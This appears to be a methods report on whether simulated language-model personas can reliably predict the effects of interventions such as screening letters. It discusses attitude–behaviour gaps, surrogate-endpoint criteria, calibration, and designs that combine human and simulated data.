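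The results partly support this account. The simulations got the direction right less often when more steps separated the change from the outcome. For tasks about networks and communication, the average score was 0.011, so correct and opposite directions were almost equally common. For tasks about social psychology and group processes, it was 0.508, almost the same as when the models answered directly. In the group discussions that Shao and colleagues simulated, the errors also differed between models. An AI facilitator helped human groups bring up 2.9 more facts, but the estimated effect was +1.0 with Claude Sonnet 5.5, +1.4 with a Qwen model and −1.8 with a Mistral model.

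Telling GLM-5.3 its own prediction before the simulation began raised its score only from 0.453 to 0.520, an increase that could be due to chance. Rewording the general instructions to the personas changed the score much more, from 0.220 with the worst of five paraphrases to 0.593 with the best. A developer could therefore get a weak or a fairly good result from the same model depending on how the instructions are worded.

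The gap between forecasting and simulating may be smaller than it appears. The models' training data probably included descriptions of many of these classic studies, so some correct forecasts could come from memory. Zheng and colleagues also counted almost any simulated difference as a direction, so random variation could cause a simulation with little or no effect to be scored as wrong. Direct forecasts avoid this problem because they don't depend on small differences between noisy averages.

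Still, the contrast helps explain why GPT-4 did so well on Ashokkumar and colleagues' experiments. In a survey experiment, a person reads something and answers a question, and nobody else reacts to the answer, so errors have few steps in which to build up. GPT-4's task was also close to forecasting, since it estimated how a described respondent would answer rather than acting as one over many rounds. Good results in survey experiments are therefore weaker evidence for the accuracy of simulated markets, online communities or meetings.

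### A track record of effects as the certificate

None of these successes depends on agreement with the GSS. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested GPT-4 by comparing simulated effects with human effects, which didn't require comparing its personas with a survey. GPT-4's record supports using a similar simulation to shortlist messages for a US survey experiment. Such a simulation could also help researchers decide which published findings to test again, a use that both Ashokkumar and colleagues and Hullman and colleagues discuss. The record is much weaker evidence that a simulation can predict the effects of a price change or a campaign in another country.

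The evidence also suggests that a simulation can be useful for predicting effects without accurately predicting individuals' answers on the GSS. Kolluri and colleagues describe the approach in the 2024 version of the work as prompting with demographic personas. Park and colleagues found that such personas predicted individuals' GSS answers barely better than giving everyone the most common answer. A developer who required high individual accuracy might therefore have rejected a method whose predicted effects correlated with the human ones at 0.81. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies used different prompts and models. When a model forecasts an effect directly, it uses no personas that a survey could validate.

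To find out whether a GSS score is a useful guide to effect error, researchers would have to measure both for many simulation systems and check whether the systems with higher scores had smaller errors. Even with 30 systems, an observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% interval from about 0.17 to 0.73. Anyone who can run a set of personas through the GSS can also run them through the 70 experiments, whose results are public. A developer could therefore measure effect error directly, after checking that the model hasn't memorised the results.

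## From stated attitudes to behaviour across a whole population

The survey experiments that GPT-4 predicted well measured people's answers to questions, but a health service that sends a reminder letter wants people to book a screening. Even a simulation that predicted every answer correctly would not show whether people do what they say they will, or whether a letter sent to everyone works as it does on a few people in a study.

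### What people say and what they do

In 1930 the sociologist Richard LaPiere began two years of travel around the United States with a young Chinese couple, at a time of strong prejudice against Chinese immigrants. According to *Attitudes and Behaviour*, a set of lecture slides from Goethe University Frankfurt, the three visited 67 hotels, auto camps and tourist homes and 184 restaurants and cafes, and only one place, an auto camp, turned them away. Six months after each visit, LaPiere wrote to ask whether the establishment would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 said no, 9 were unsure and 1 said yes. He got similar replies from 128 places the group had never visited, so the visits can't explain the answers.

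LaPiere's 1934 study is famous but flawed. A waiter or desk clerk served the couple, while a manager or owner may have answered the letter. In the letter, LaPiere asked about Chinese people in general, but the staff met two charming, well-dressed guests who spoke unaccented English and usually had a white American with them. The couple also got service 31 times when LaPiere was absent. And because he asked what the establishment would do, he measured an intention more than an attitude. Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that the real discrepancy was between people's tendency to act and what a questionnaire measures. This is the discrepancy that matters for personas, because developers validate them against questionnaires.

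Later reviews measured the gap. Armitage and Christian (2003), in *From Attitudes to Behaviour*, describe Allan Wicker's 1969 review of 42 studies, in which the correlation between attitudes and behaviour averaged about 0.15 and rarely exceeded 0.30. At 0.15, attitudes account for only about 2% of the variation in behaviour. Wallace, Paulson and colleagues (2005), in *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?*, combined 797 studies and found a much higher average correlation of 0.41, which accounts for about 17% of the variation. The correlation fell to 0.30 for behaviour that was harder and under more social pressure than average.

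How well a stated attitude predicts behaviour depends heavily on how closely the question matches the behaviour. Davidson and Jaccard (1979) compared married women's attitudes with their use of oral contraceptives over the following two years.

| Attitude towards | Correlation with use |
|---|---|
| Birth control | 0.08 |
| Oral contraceptives | 0.32 |
| Using oral contraceptives | 0.53 |
| Using oral contraceptives during the next two years | 0.57 |

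Most GSS attitude questions resemble the first row. One is about confidence in medicine, for example, but according to *Attitude theory and measurement in implementation science*, attitudes to doctors or health policy don't predict whether someone gets a cancer screening. Personas could match every such answer and still contain no information about who will book a screening.

How well an attitude predicts behaviour also depends on the kind of attitude. Glasman and Albarracín (2006), in *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior*, analysed studies in which people formed an attitude to something unfamiliar. These attitudes predicted later behaviour better when they were stable and easy to recall. Prediction was also better when people had direct experience of the thing and were confident in their attitude. In an intervention test, people have usually just read about a new product or policy,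 and they often have neither that experience nor that confidence.

The argument for certification was also based on the GSS questions about behaviour, such as church attendance. But the answers are self-reports, which aren't always accurate. In 1993, Hadaway, Marler and Chaves compared polls with counts of people in American churches and concluded that actual attendance was about half the rate reported in polls, so a persona that matches the GSS on church attendance reproduces the exaggeration.

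### Changing an intention and changing what people do

All of these correlations concern which people act, but an intervention test needs to predict how much behaviour changes. Suppose 50% of people intend to book a screening and 80% of them do, so 40% book. A letter then raises that 50% to 60%. If the newly persuaded followed through at the same rate as the others, bookings would rise by 8 percentage points. But they were harder to persuade, and if only 30% of them follow through, bookings rise by 3 points. Changes in intention can also understate the effect on behaviour. A letter that includes a telephone number might raise bookings by helping people who already meant to book, without changing anyone's intentions.

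In 2006, Webb and Sheeran reviewed 47 experiments on whether changing people's intentions changes their behaviour. Interventions that raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations on average changed behaviour by only 0.36. A particular intervention can raise intentions and have almost no effect on behaviour. In 2021, Campos-Mercade and colleagues tested ways to encourage COVID-19 vaccination in Sweden and checked participants' vaccination records. A payment of about $24 raised the vaccination rate by 4.2 percentage points. Several nudges, such as asking people to think of arguments for vaccination, raised stated intentions but had no clear effect on vaccinations. A simulation that perfectly reproduced the participants' answers would therefore have made those nudges look effective.

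Personas may make this problem worse. In Li and Ji's climate experiment, belief and tree planting were much more strongly correlated among the personas than among people. The interviews that improved Park and colleagues' GSS results didn't reduce the errors in games played for money.

### When one person's treatment affects another

The average treatment effect, as defined at the start, assumes that a person's outcome depends only on whether that person gets the letter. If the outcome also depends on who else gets one, statisticians call this *interference*. There are then two effects to distinguish: the effect of sending one more letter when hardly anyone else has one, and the effect of sending letters to everybody instead of nobody.

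Vaccination is the standard example. Suppose each person with a disease would infect two others if nobody were immune. In a simple epidemic model, about 80% of the population eventually catch it. If a trial gives a perfect vaccine to 1% of people, none of them falls ill, while about 80% of the others do, so the measured effect is 80 percentage points. Vaccinating half the population would make the outbreak die out, because each infected person would then infect at most one other. A planner extrapolating from the trial might expect it only to halve infections, from 80% to 40%. A trial in the half-vaccinated population would find almost no difference between vaccinated and unvaccinated people, because the vaccine had protected both.

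Social norms can also amplify an effect. Say the screening letter raises a person's chance of booking by 4 points, and that each extra point in the neighbours' booking rate adds another half a point. If everyone gets the letter, the total effect is

$$4 + 2 + 1 + \dots = \frac{4}{1-0.5} = 8 \text{ points.}$$

Scarcity works in the opposite direction. If the clinics only have appointments for 40% of residents and would fill them all without a letter, a letter sent to half the residents might produce a booking rate of 42% among recipients and 38% among everyone else. The experiment shows an effect of 4 points, but the recipients have only taken appointments from their neighbours, so sending the letter to everyone would leave the overall booking rate at 40%.

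Crépon and colleagues (2013) varied the share of young jobseekers who received job-search help across 235 local labour markets in France. Those who got help were more likely to find stable work at first, but partly because they took jobs that other jobseekers in the same area would have got.

Most persona studies run each persona separately. Even with a million personas, they therefore simulate the letter's effect on a person when nobody else's behaviour changes. Ordinary survey experiments on people have the same limitation.

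### When people adapt to a policy

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that models fitted to past data are a poor guide to the effects of new policies, because the patterns in the data depend on the policies people were used to. This is now known as the Lucas critique.

His best-known example is the link between inflation and unemployment. Suppose workers and employers expect prices to rise by 2% a year. In a year when prices rise by 4%, firms earn more than they planned and hire more people, and unemployment falls from 6% to 5%. If a government treats this as a permanent trade-off and aims for 4% inflation every year, everyone comes to expect 4%. Workers then ask for higher wages to match, firms no longer gain from the extra hiring, and unemployment returns to 6%.

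Similarly, a surprise discount may raise a shop's sales by 30% in a one-week trial. But if the shop repeats it every month, customers learn to wait for it, and a rival may cut its own prices.

Language models learn from text about how people behaved under earlier policies, so the critique applies to personas too. Personas do have one advantage over Lucas's equations, because a developer can describe the new policy to them. A persona that reads about a monthly discount may well decide to wait. But the developer has to think of mentioning the discount, and the simulation also needs a source for the rival's response. The critique matters more for interventions that give people good reason to reorganise their lives, such as a new tax or benefit, than for a reminder letter.

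### Predicting the results of field experiments

Field experiments measure what people do in ordinary life, such as whether they donate or find a job. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, tested GPT models on 276 field experiments from leading economics journals. They used Claude to extract each experiment's set-up and conclusions, and to write two false versions of every conclusion. For example, if the true finding was that housing vouchers reduce employment, the false versions were that vouchers increase employment and that the two are unrelated. For each conclusion, the GPT model read the set-up and chose among the three versions 20 times. Its accuracy was the share of correct choices.

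GPT-4o averaged 78% accuracy over 1,261 conclusions when it first considered which factors were decisive, and 75% when it answered directly. Random guessing would score 33%. A fairer baseline might be nearer 50%, because journals prefer to publish effects, which probably means "no relationship" is rarely the right answer. Even so, 78% is a good result, and it concerns real behaviour.

The scoring covers only the direction of an effect. Chen and colleagues removed the figures from 86 conclusions that stated a size, so "job training increases income by 30%" became "job training increases income". A screening letter that raises bookings by 1 point would therefore count the same as one that raises them by 5. The models also forecast findings from a description of the study, without simulating any participants.

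Accuracy was highest for papers published in 2024, after GPT-4o's training data ended. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that memorisation played little part. This evidence is weakened because economists often circulate a working paper years before a journal publishes it, so the training data may include earlier versions of these papers.

The model was right almost every time on 71% of the conclusions and almost never on 18%, so asking it again would not have exposed most of its mistakes. Chen and colleagues link the failures to ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, but no topic was significantly related to accuracy on its own, and only some combinations of topic and positive or negative tone were. In the set-up with the highest accuracy, topic and tone together explained less than 2% of the variation, so they would hardly have helped a developer decide which predictions to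 distrust.

### Predicting purchase intent

Market researchers often ask people how likely they are to buy a product, on a scale from 1 to 5. Language models asked for a number tend to choose 3. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that avoids this. Each persona sees a product and writes a short reply in its own words. A second model converts the reply into numbers that represent its meaning and compares it with five reference statements, one for each point on the scale. The closer the reply is to a statement, the more probability the corresponding rating receives.

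Maier and colleagues, from Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs, tested the method on 57 surveys of personal care products with 9,300 participants. The method reached about 90% of the highest correlation that the human data allowed. To estimate that maximum, they repeatedly split each survey's participants in half and correlated the two halves' average ratings across products. The 90% is a ratio of two correlations, so it does not mean that the personas predicted 90% of purchases.

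The study measured what people said they would buy, not what they bought, and the products were hypothetical concepts. Morwitz, Steckel and Gupta found in 2007 that stated intentions predict sales better for existing products than for new ones, and better for durable goods than for everyday ones. New personal care products are in the less predictable group in both comparisons. Maier and colleagues note that personas can't capture budgets or exposure to marketing. They also note that they adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys, so the method may do less well on other products.

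In an extra test, they removed all demographic details from the Gemini 2.0 Flash personas. The spread of ratings became more realistic, with its similarity to the human ratings rising from 0.80 to 0.91. But the personas became much worse at telling popular products from unpopular ones, falling from 92% to 50% of the attainable correlation. A company that chose the version with the more realistic spread would therefore have chosen the one less useful for selecting a product.

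### A simulated society and its vaccine policies

Personas that interact could in principle capture how people influence each other. In *Can A Society of Generative Agents Simulate Human Behavior*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2025) built VacSim, a society of 100 interacting personas, to compare policies against vaccine hesitancy. Every simulated week, each persona reads pandemic news, a description of the policy and messages from other personas. It then writes its own message and states how likely it is to get vaccinated. The policies are cash payments, community ambassadors and mandates, each in a weak and a strong version (a payment of $10 or $50, for instance).

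The validation had several stages:

- Hou and colleagues adjusted how random the personas' answers were until hesitancy at the start came close to the 45% in a large US survey. This worked for some models, while GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 stayed more than 20 points away.
- They checked that strong policies reduced hesitancy more than weak ones, and dropped three models that failed.
- They compared 35 weeks of simulated hesitancy with the trend in the same survey. The best curve from Llama 3.1 was off by 2.82 points on average.
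- They asked 18 researchers to rank the six policies. Llama 3.1's ranking agreed with theirs on most pairs of policies (a rank correlation of 0.73, $p = 0.056$).

None of these stages compares a simulated policy effect with a measured one. The first shows only agreement with survey data, which was achieved by adjusting the simulation. Matching the trend is a harder test, but several policies were in force at once in the United States, so a simulation could reproduce the national curve while getting each policy's contribution wrong. The ranking shows that the model's output agreed with the experts' expectations, but both could have drawn on the same literature. The outcome in every stage is also a stated attitude, and the Swedish nudges show that changing stated attitudes may do little to change vaccination rates.

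Simulating the interaction also adds a risk. If the personas persuade each other too easily, their messages spread the error through the network, much like the bias cascades that Zheng and colleagues described. Hou and colleagues had to instruct the models to be stubborn when necessary, because arguments for vaccination convinced some of them too easily. They present VacSim as an early exploration and say it should not serve as definitive policy guidance.

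### Do surveys of people have the same problem?

Much of this also applies to survey experiments with real people, which organisations rely on all the time. An advocate of personas can fairly object to a standard that human surveys would also fail.

The objection is right about part of the error. Let $\tau_B$ be the intervention's effect on the population's behaviour, $\tau_S$ its effect on people's answers in a survey experiment, and $\hat{\tau}$ its effect on the personas' answers. Then

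$$\hat{\tau}-\tau_B = \underbrace{(\hat{\tau}-\tau_S)}_{\text{added by simulation}} + \underbrace{(\tau_S-\tau_B)}_{\text{shared with human surveys}} .$$

| Source of error | People answering a survey | Personas answering it separately |
|---|---|---|
| Intentions that people don't act on | Yes | Yes |
| Influence of other people's treatment | Yes | Yes |
| Adaptation to the policy | Yes | Yes |
| Reading a message that most people would throw away | Yes | Yes |
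| Over- or underestimating how answers change | Only through chance and who takes part | Yes, also through the model's own errors |
| User drift | No | Yes |

*The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, a meta-analysis, found that asking people what they intend to do slightly changes what they do afterwards. A researcher who asks participants about their intentions and then follows them up may therefore see more bookings than the letter alone would have produced. Surveying personas avoids this problem because it doesn't affect any patient.

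The errors added by simulation also make the errors that personas share with surveys harder to correct. Suppose a letter raises bookings by 2 points, people's stated intentions by 6 and the personas' stated intentions by 12. A health service that has run many campaigns may know that about a third of the change in people's intentions turns into bookings, so it would convert the 6 points into 2. The same rule applied to the personas gives 4 points, twice the real effect. The service learned the rule from people's answers and has no reason to expect it to work for a model's.

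The weight of the objection depends on what the service would do instead of using personas. If it would run a survey experiment, the errors that both methods share don't favour either, and only the errors the simulation adds count against it. But the service could instead send the letter to 5,000 randomly chosen patients and compare their bookings with those of 5,000 others. This would measure the effect to within about 2 points and avoid the gap between intentions and behaviour, although it wouldn't show whether the clinics could cope if everyone got the letter.

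## What human data and assumptions would justify relying on simulated effects

An organisation needs personas mainly when it can't test every draft on real people, as a health service might test a letter on 10,000 patients. It then has to rely on a substitute for the outcome it cares about. Medical researchers have long had the same problem, because a trial that waits for patients to die or recover can take years. They often measure a *surrogate endpoint* instead, such as blood pressure in place of strokes.

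### A drug that improved the marker and killed patients

After a heart attack, people with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppress extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs saved lives. Its researchers first confirmed that a drug reduced each patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patients to the drug or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

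The drugs suppressed the extra beats, and the number of extra beats predicted death in untreated patients. But the drugs also affected the heart in ways the count didn't measure. A high GSS score resembles the evidence doctors had before the trial, since it shows that simulated answers match those of people who have received no intervention.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter condition for surrogates. Among patients with the same value of the surrogate, the true outcome must not depend on treatment. If the heart drugs had worked only by suppressing extra beats, patients with ten extra beats an hour would have had the same risk of death with or without a drug.

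### Surrogacy, comparability and calibration

Persson and colleagues at Spotify apply Prentice's criterion to A/B tests, which randomly show each user one of two versions of something. Let $W$ be 1 for people who get the letter and 0 for the others. Let $X$ be each person's known characteristics, $Y$ the human outcome and $Y^*$ the simulated one.

Simulated outcomes could replace human ones if the two had the same distribution among people with the same characteristics, both with the letter and without it, a condition called *distributional equivalence*. For an average effect, equal averages would be enough. Persson and colleagues consider even equal averages unrealistic in most cases, and show that two weaker assumptions are sufficient together.

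*Surrogacy* is Prentice's condition, with the simulated outcome as the surrogate:

$$Y \perp W \mid X, Y^*.$$

The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of". Among people with the same characteristics and the same simulated outcome, those who got the letter must be as likely to book as those who didn't.

*Comparability* concerns the step from a human experiment ($P=0$) to a purely simulated one ($P=1$):

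$$Y \perp P \mid X, Y^*.$$

A given simulated outcome must correspond to the same average human outcome in both the human and the simulated experiment. The simulated experiment must also stay within the range of characteristics and simulated outcomes that occurred in the human one.

A developer can then use the human experiment to estimate a *calibration function*, the average human outcome for each combination of characteristics and simulated outcome:

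$$\mu(x,y^*) = E[\,Y \mid X=x,\ Y^*=y^*,\ P=0\,].$$

The average treatment effect is

$$\tau = E[\mu(X,Y^*) \mid P=1, W=1] - E[\mu(X,Y^*) \mid P=1, W=0].$$

The developer replaces each persona's answer with the human outcome that usually goes with that answer, then compares the personas that got the letter with those that didn't.

Suppose an earlier experiment included a persona for each participant. Of the people whose personas said they would book a screening, 55% did so. Of the people whose personas said they would not, 25% booked anyway. In a new simulation, 50% of personas say yes without the letter and 62% with it. The calibrated booking rates are

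$$0.50 \times 55 + 0.50 \times 25 = 40\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.62 \times 55 + 0.38 \times 25 = 43.6\%,$$

so a raw effect of 12 points becomes 3.6.

The personas were far too willing to book, but calibration corrected for this because it adjusts for differences in level and scale. It can't correct for an influence that the personas miss. Suppose the new letter includes a direct telephone number, which makes booking easier but leaves the personas' answers unchanged. The booking rates among recipients might then be 60% and 30% instead of 55% and 25%. The true effect would be 8.6 points, but the calibrated estimate would still be 3.6.

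### Checking the assumptions on past experiments

Persson and colleagues propose a test that can refute surrogacy. A developer estimates the calibration function on some participants in a past experiment, predicts the outcomes of the others, and compares the average prediction with the average outcome in each arm. If the predicted booking rate is 43.6% but 48.6% of 2,500 recipients booked, the gap is about five standard errors, and surrogacy has failed unless the calibration function was a poor fit.

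Passing is weaker evidence because, with a standard error of 1 point, errors of 1.5 points in opposite directions in the two arms would go undetected and add up to a 3-point error in the effect.

For comparability, they calculate how much harm a lack of overlap could do. Let $B$ be the largest absolute value the outcome can take. Let $TV_0$ and $TV_1$ be the total variation distances between the human and simulated experiments, without and with the letter, for characteristics and simulated outcomes taken together. The calibrated effects in the two experiments then differ by at most

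$$2B\,(TV_0 + TV_1).$$

A booking counts as 1 and no booking as 0, so $B=1$. If both distances are 0.05, which would be a close match, the limit is 0.20, or 20 points. Because the outcome can't be negative, a sharper calculation halves this to 10 points, still more than twice the letter's effect. The limit describes the worst case, and real errors are usually much smaller because many differences between the populations affect both arms equally. It also covers only errors from a lack of overlap, so it doesn't account for the telephone number.

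Random variation in the model's answers causes a further problem. If a persona gives a different answer each time, a single answer is a noisy guide to the person, and the calibration function comes out too flat. In the simplest linear case, the estimated effect shrinks to a fraction $R_K$ of the true one:

$$R_K = \frac{V}{V + \sigma^2/K}.$$

$V$ is the variance in the personas' average answers among people with the same known characteristics, $\sigma^2$ is the variance between runs of the same persona, and $K$ is the number of runs averaged per persona. If $\sigma^2$ is twice $V$, one run per persona recovers a third of the effect and ten runs recover 83%. A true effect of 4 points would appear as 1.3 points with one run and 3.3 with ten. Adding more personas with one run each would not correct this underestimate.

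### Calibration on real headlines

Upworthy, a US website, ran thousands of randomised experiments on its headlines between 2013 and 2015. Persson and colleagues used 417 in which one headline was a question and the other was not. For each headline, they averaged ten predictions from GPT-4o-mini of how many people would click, and they calibrated the predictions on other experiments from the archive.

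| Source of the estimate | Effect of a question on the click rate, in percentage points | Share of the human effect |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.116 | 100% |
| Raw predictions | −0.045 | 39% |
| Linear calibration | −0.056 | 48% |
| Random forest | −0.079 | 68% |
| Boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% |

The last two rows come from machine-learning methods that can fit curved relationships. Persson and colleagues conclude that these methods close the gap, because the remaining differences are within sampling error. That conclusion is generous, because both estimates still miss about a third of the human effect and the data are too noisy to show whether the true gap is zero. For the random forest, a 95% interval for the gap would run from about −0.02 to 0.10 points, and a gap of 0.10 would be most of the human effect.

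The checks were similarly inconclusive. The surrogacy test rejected the linear calibration and passed the two flexible ones, but the flexible calibrations had average prediction errors of 0.079 and 0.070 points, more than half the size of the effect. The distances between earlier and later experiments were 0.83 and 0.82, which limit the error from that shift to 3.30. This limit is uninformative because no effect on a click rate can exceed 1. The actual error from the shift was at most 0.013 points.

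Persson and colleagues also did not use personas in the usual sense, because the model estimated how a typical Facebook user would react. Its raw predictions were too small, whereas GPT-4's predictions in the survey experiments were too large.

### What a GSS score says about these assumptions

Apart from its wording experiments, the GSS has no treated group. Testing surrogacy requires comparing treated with untreated people, so a GSS score provides no evidence about it.

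The score is somewhat relevant to comparability. If the relationship between simulated and human answers is the same across regions and years, a developer has a reason to expect a calibration for one population to work for another. But this would be evidence about GSS questions, and the health service needs the relationship to hold for screening appointments. An overall agreement rate also doesn't measure whether the relationship is stable, since personas with a constant bias would score badly but could still satisfy both assumptions.

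No survey or past experiment can establish that surrogacy holds for a letter nobody has received, or that the old calibration still applies. Testing either assumption requires outcomes from people who got that letter. Experiments with earlier letters can show only that the assumptions held for those letters, and the case for extending them to a new letter is stronger when it resembles the old ones. Persson and colleagues make a similar point about training. They expect surrogacy to be most plausible for a model trained on a company's own experiments and least plausible for a general model. Companies selling personas for entirely new products and policies are therefore relying on these assumptions where they are hardest to defend.

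### A record of simulated and human effects

An organisation that runs many experiments can check more directly whether its simulated effects have predicted the human ones. Medical statisticians call this *trial-level surrogacy*. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, shows that Prentice's condition neither implies trial-level surrogacy nor follows from it. For example, people whose personas say yes might be 30 percentage points more likely to act than people whose personas say no in a screening campaign, but no more likely in a recycling campaign. Prentice's condition could hold in both campaigns, but a simulated effect of 12 points would correspond to a human effect of 3.6 points for screening and zero for recycling.

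Schultzberg's paper is about automated quality scores for AI products, but its method also works with simulated effects. An organisation uses past interventions to estimate the probability that a new one will have zero or negative effect on people, given its simulated effect. If that probability is at most, say, 10%, it adopts the intervention without a human experiment. If the probability of a positive effect is at most 10%, it drops the intervention. Otherwise, it tests the intervention on people.

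In one of Schultzberg's illustrations, the effects on the score explain 60% of the variation in human effects, which would be an excellent record. The rule still adopts only 14% of interventions and drops 6%, so 80% need a human experiment. Estimating the relationship between score effects and human effects adds more error. With 100 past interventions and a permitted error rate of 5%, one in five simulated organisations ended up with a rule that exceeded that rate.

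The rule also needs past interventions of the same kind. Schultzberg constructs an example in which the score is unrelated to the human effect within each of two groups, yet the squared correlation is 0.81 when the groups are combined. An organisation that adopts interventions without testing them also stops collecting the results that would reveal a decline in accuracy. Schultzberg proposes testing a random sample of the adopted interventions.

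When Schultzberg applied the method to 183 Upworthy headlines, GPT-4o-mini's ratings explained about 2% of the variation in effects on clicks. A headline would have needed an improvement of 134 points on a 100-point scale to skip the human experiment, so all 183 required one under the rule. The model had rated how clearly each headline conveyed what readers would get, not how tempting it was. The result shows that the rule can prevent reliance on a weak predictor, but it provides little evidence about simulations designed to predict clicks.

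### Designs that keep people in the estimate

Developers often check personas against some human data and then use them alone. *This human study did not involve human subjects*, by Hullman and colleagues, calls this heuristic validation and argues that it can't rule out systematic error even when the personas are very accurate. The paper cites a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, but its mistakes were related to the variables under study. As a result, a standard analysis of those labels was off by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

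The alternative is to keep a human sample in the final estimate and use personas to make it more precise. *Prediction-powered inference* does this. For an average, the estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{Y}_n - \lambda\left(\bar{f}_n - \bar{f}_N\right).$$

Here $\bar{Y}_n$ is the average outcome of the $n$ people in the study, $\bar{f}_n$ is the average answer of those people's personas, and $\bar{f}_N$ is the average answer of a much larger set of personas that represents the whole population. The number $\lambda$ is the weight given to the personas' answers.

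Suppose the health service randomly assigns 1,000 patients, half of them to the letter, and sets $\lambda$ to 0.3.

| | People who booked | Their personas | 10,000 other personas | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the letter | 46% | 60% | 56% | 46 − 0.3 × 4 = 44.8% |
| Without the letter | 39% | 48% | 50% | 39 + 0.3 × 2 = 39.6% |
| Effect | +7 | | | +5.2 |

The personas of the people who got the letter were keener than personas in general (60% against 56%). This suggests that the people in that group were, by chance, slightly more willing than average, so the method lowers the group's booking rate slightly. The personas' general over-optimism cancels out because it affects both persona averages.

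With a large enough sample, the method gives valid estimates and confidence intervals however inaccurate the personas are. It assumes that the model did not train on the study's data, and that the people and the larger set of personas represent the same population or can be weighted to do so. If the personas are useless, the best $\lambda$ is close to 0, and the estimate is close to the result from the human data alone.

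How much personas reduce the number of people a study needs depends on the correlation $\rho$ between personas' answers and people's outcomes within each arm. With an unlimited supply of personas, a study needs $1-\rho^2$ times as many people as it would without personas to reach the same precision.

| Correlation | People needed to match a human-only study of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 990 |
| 0.3 | 910 |
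| 0.5 | 750 |
| 0.7 | 510 |
| 0.9 | 190 |

Here, predicting individuals accurately reduces the number of people the study needs, while the human data keep it valid. Matching the population's average does not reduce that number. The digital twins that Ahn and colleagues tested explained 4.44% of the variance in how people differed from the average, which would reduce a sample of 1,000 by about 44 people. In the example above, a correlation of 0.3 would reduce the margin of error on the effect from about 6.1 points to 5.9.

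The savings in human data have also been modest in practice. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska and colleagues added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The combined data were no more precise than 11,275 human decisions alone would have been.

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, used four small language models to estimate average energy intake from a US diet survey and average answers to two Pew questions. The simulated averages alone were off by 35% to 86%, depending on how the researchers prompted or fine-tuned the models. Correcting them with 100 human responses and a well-chosen $\lambda$ reduced the error to between 2.8% and 5.4%.

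Most of that improvement came from the 100 people. Averaged over the three questions, adding thousands of personas made the sample about as informative as 101 to 107 people, a gain of 1% to 7%. The best single result was a 14% gain. When Krsteski and colleagues gave the personas full weight ($\lambda=1$), the estimates were less precise than those from the human responses alone. They also found that a fixed number of human responses is more useful for the correction than for fine-tuning.

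These were averages, and estimating an effect takes far more data. An experiment with 50 people in each arm would estimate the letter's effect on bookings with a margin of error of about 19 percentage points.

van Loon and Kanopka, in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, extend the approach to randomised experiments in which researchers have predictions for everyone and outcomes for only some participants. Their estimates of the average treatment effect are unbiased even in small samples, provided that the researchers follow the design. Unbiased means right on average over many repetitions, so any single small study can still be far off. They also provide software for dividing a budget between people and predictions.

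If the researcher will observe everyone's outcome anyway, it is even simpler to treat the prediction as one more background characteristic, like age. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) describes a method of this kind that keeps the estimated effect unbiased regardless of the model's accuracy, and *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* (2025) describes another that first corrects the predictions. The gain in precision depends on what the researcher already knows. In an application at a technology platform, *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) found that predictions from users' past activity added little beyond each user's previous value of the outcome. A health service may likewise learn more from whether a patient attended the last screening than from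 a persona.

For all these designs, Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers with enough human data to correct the personas reliably would be just as satisfied using the human data alone. In many studies, they will be. The extra effort of adding personas is easier to justify when each participant is expensive and the decision needs a precise estimate.

### Matching the evidence to the use

How much human data an organisation needs depends on what it wants the personas for.

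| Use | Error that matters | Test that would detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting survey questions | Personas understand a question that people misread | Interviews in which people explain their answers |
| Screening messages | Rejecting a message that works | A human experiment that includes some rejected messages |
| Ranking options | Choosing an option much worse than the best | Past experiments that compared options on the same subject |
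| Estimating an effect | An effect error large enough to change the decision | A human experiment, or predictions for past interventions held out of the calibration |
| Choosing a policy for a small group | The wrong size or direction of effect in that group | A human experiment with enough members of the group |

When a persona stumbles over a draft survey question, the researcher has a reason to reread it, but people may still be confused by questions that personas answer easily. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026) suggests using personas to find faulty routing, such as a questionnaire that asks people without children about their children's school. A developer can measure how well this works by planting ten known faults in a draft and counting how many the personas expose. Researchers still need to interview a few people.

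Suppose a charity uses personas to choose eight of 40 draft messages for a human experiment. The experiment can identify weak messages among the eight, but it will miss any strong ones among the rejected drafts. To check the screening, the charity could also test four drawn at random from the 32 rejected drafts. If those four do as well on average as the eight, the personas have not helped. A large simulated effect is weak evidence by itself. In replications by Cui and colleagues, cited by Hullman and colleagues, up to 83% of the effects that were not significant among people became significant in simulation.

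When an organisation uses personas to rank options, some mistakes matter more than others. If three letters raise bookings by 5, 4.5 and 1 points, choosing the second-best letter loses half a point, while choosing the worst loses four. The organisation should therefore measure the average loss from following the personas' first choice in past experiments, and compare it with the loss from choosing at random or asking its own staff. These experiments should be about the same subject and preferably unpublished.

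To estimate an intervention's effect by simulation, an organisation with many past experiments can calibrate its simulation on some of them and predict the rest. If it states a 95% interval for each prediction, about 95% of the human effects should fall inside, after allowing for noise in the human results. Verifying this takes many experiments, because even if 20 of 20 intervals contain the human effect, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%.

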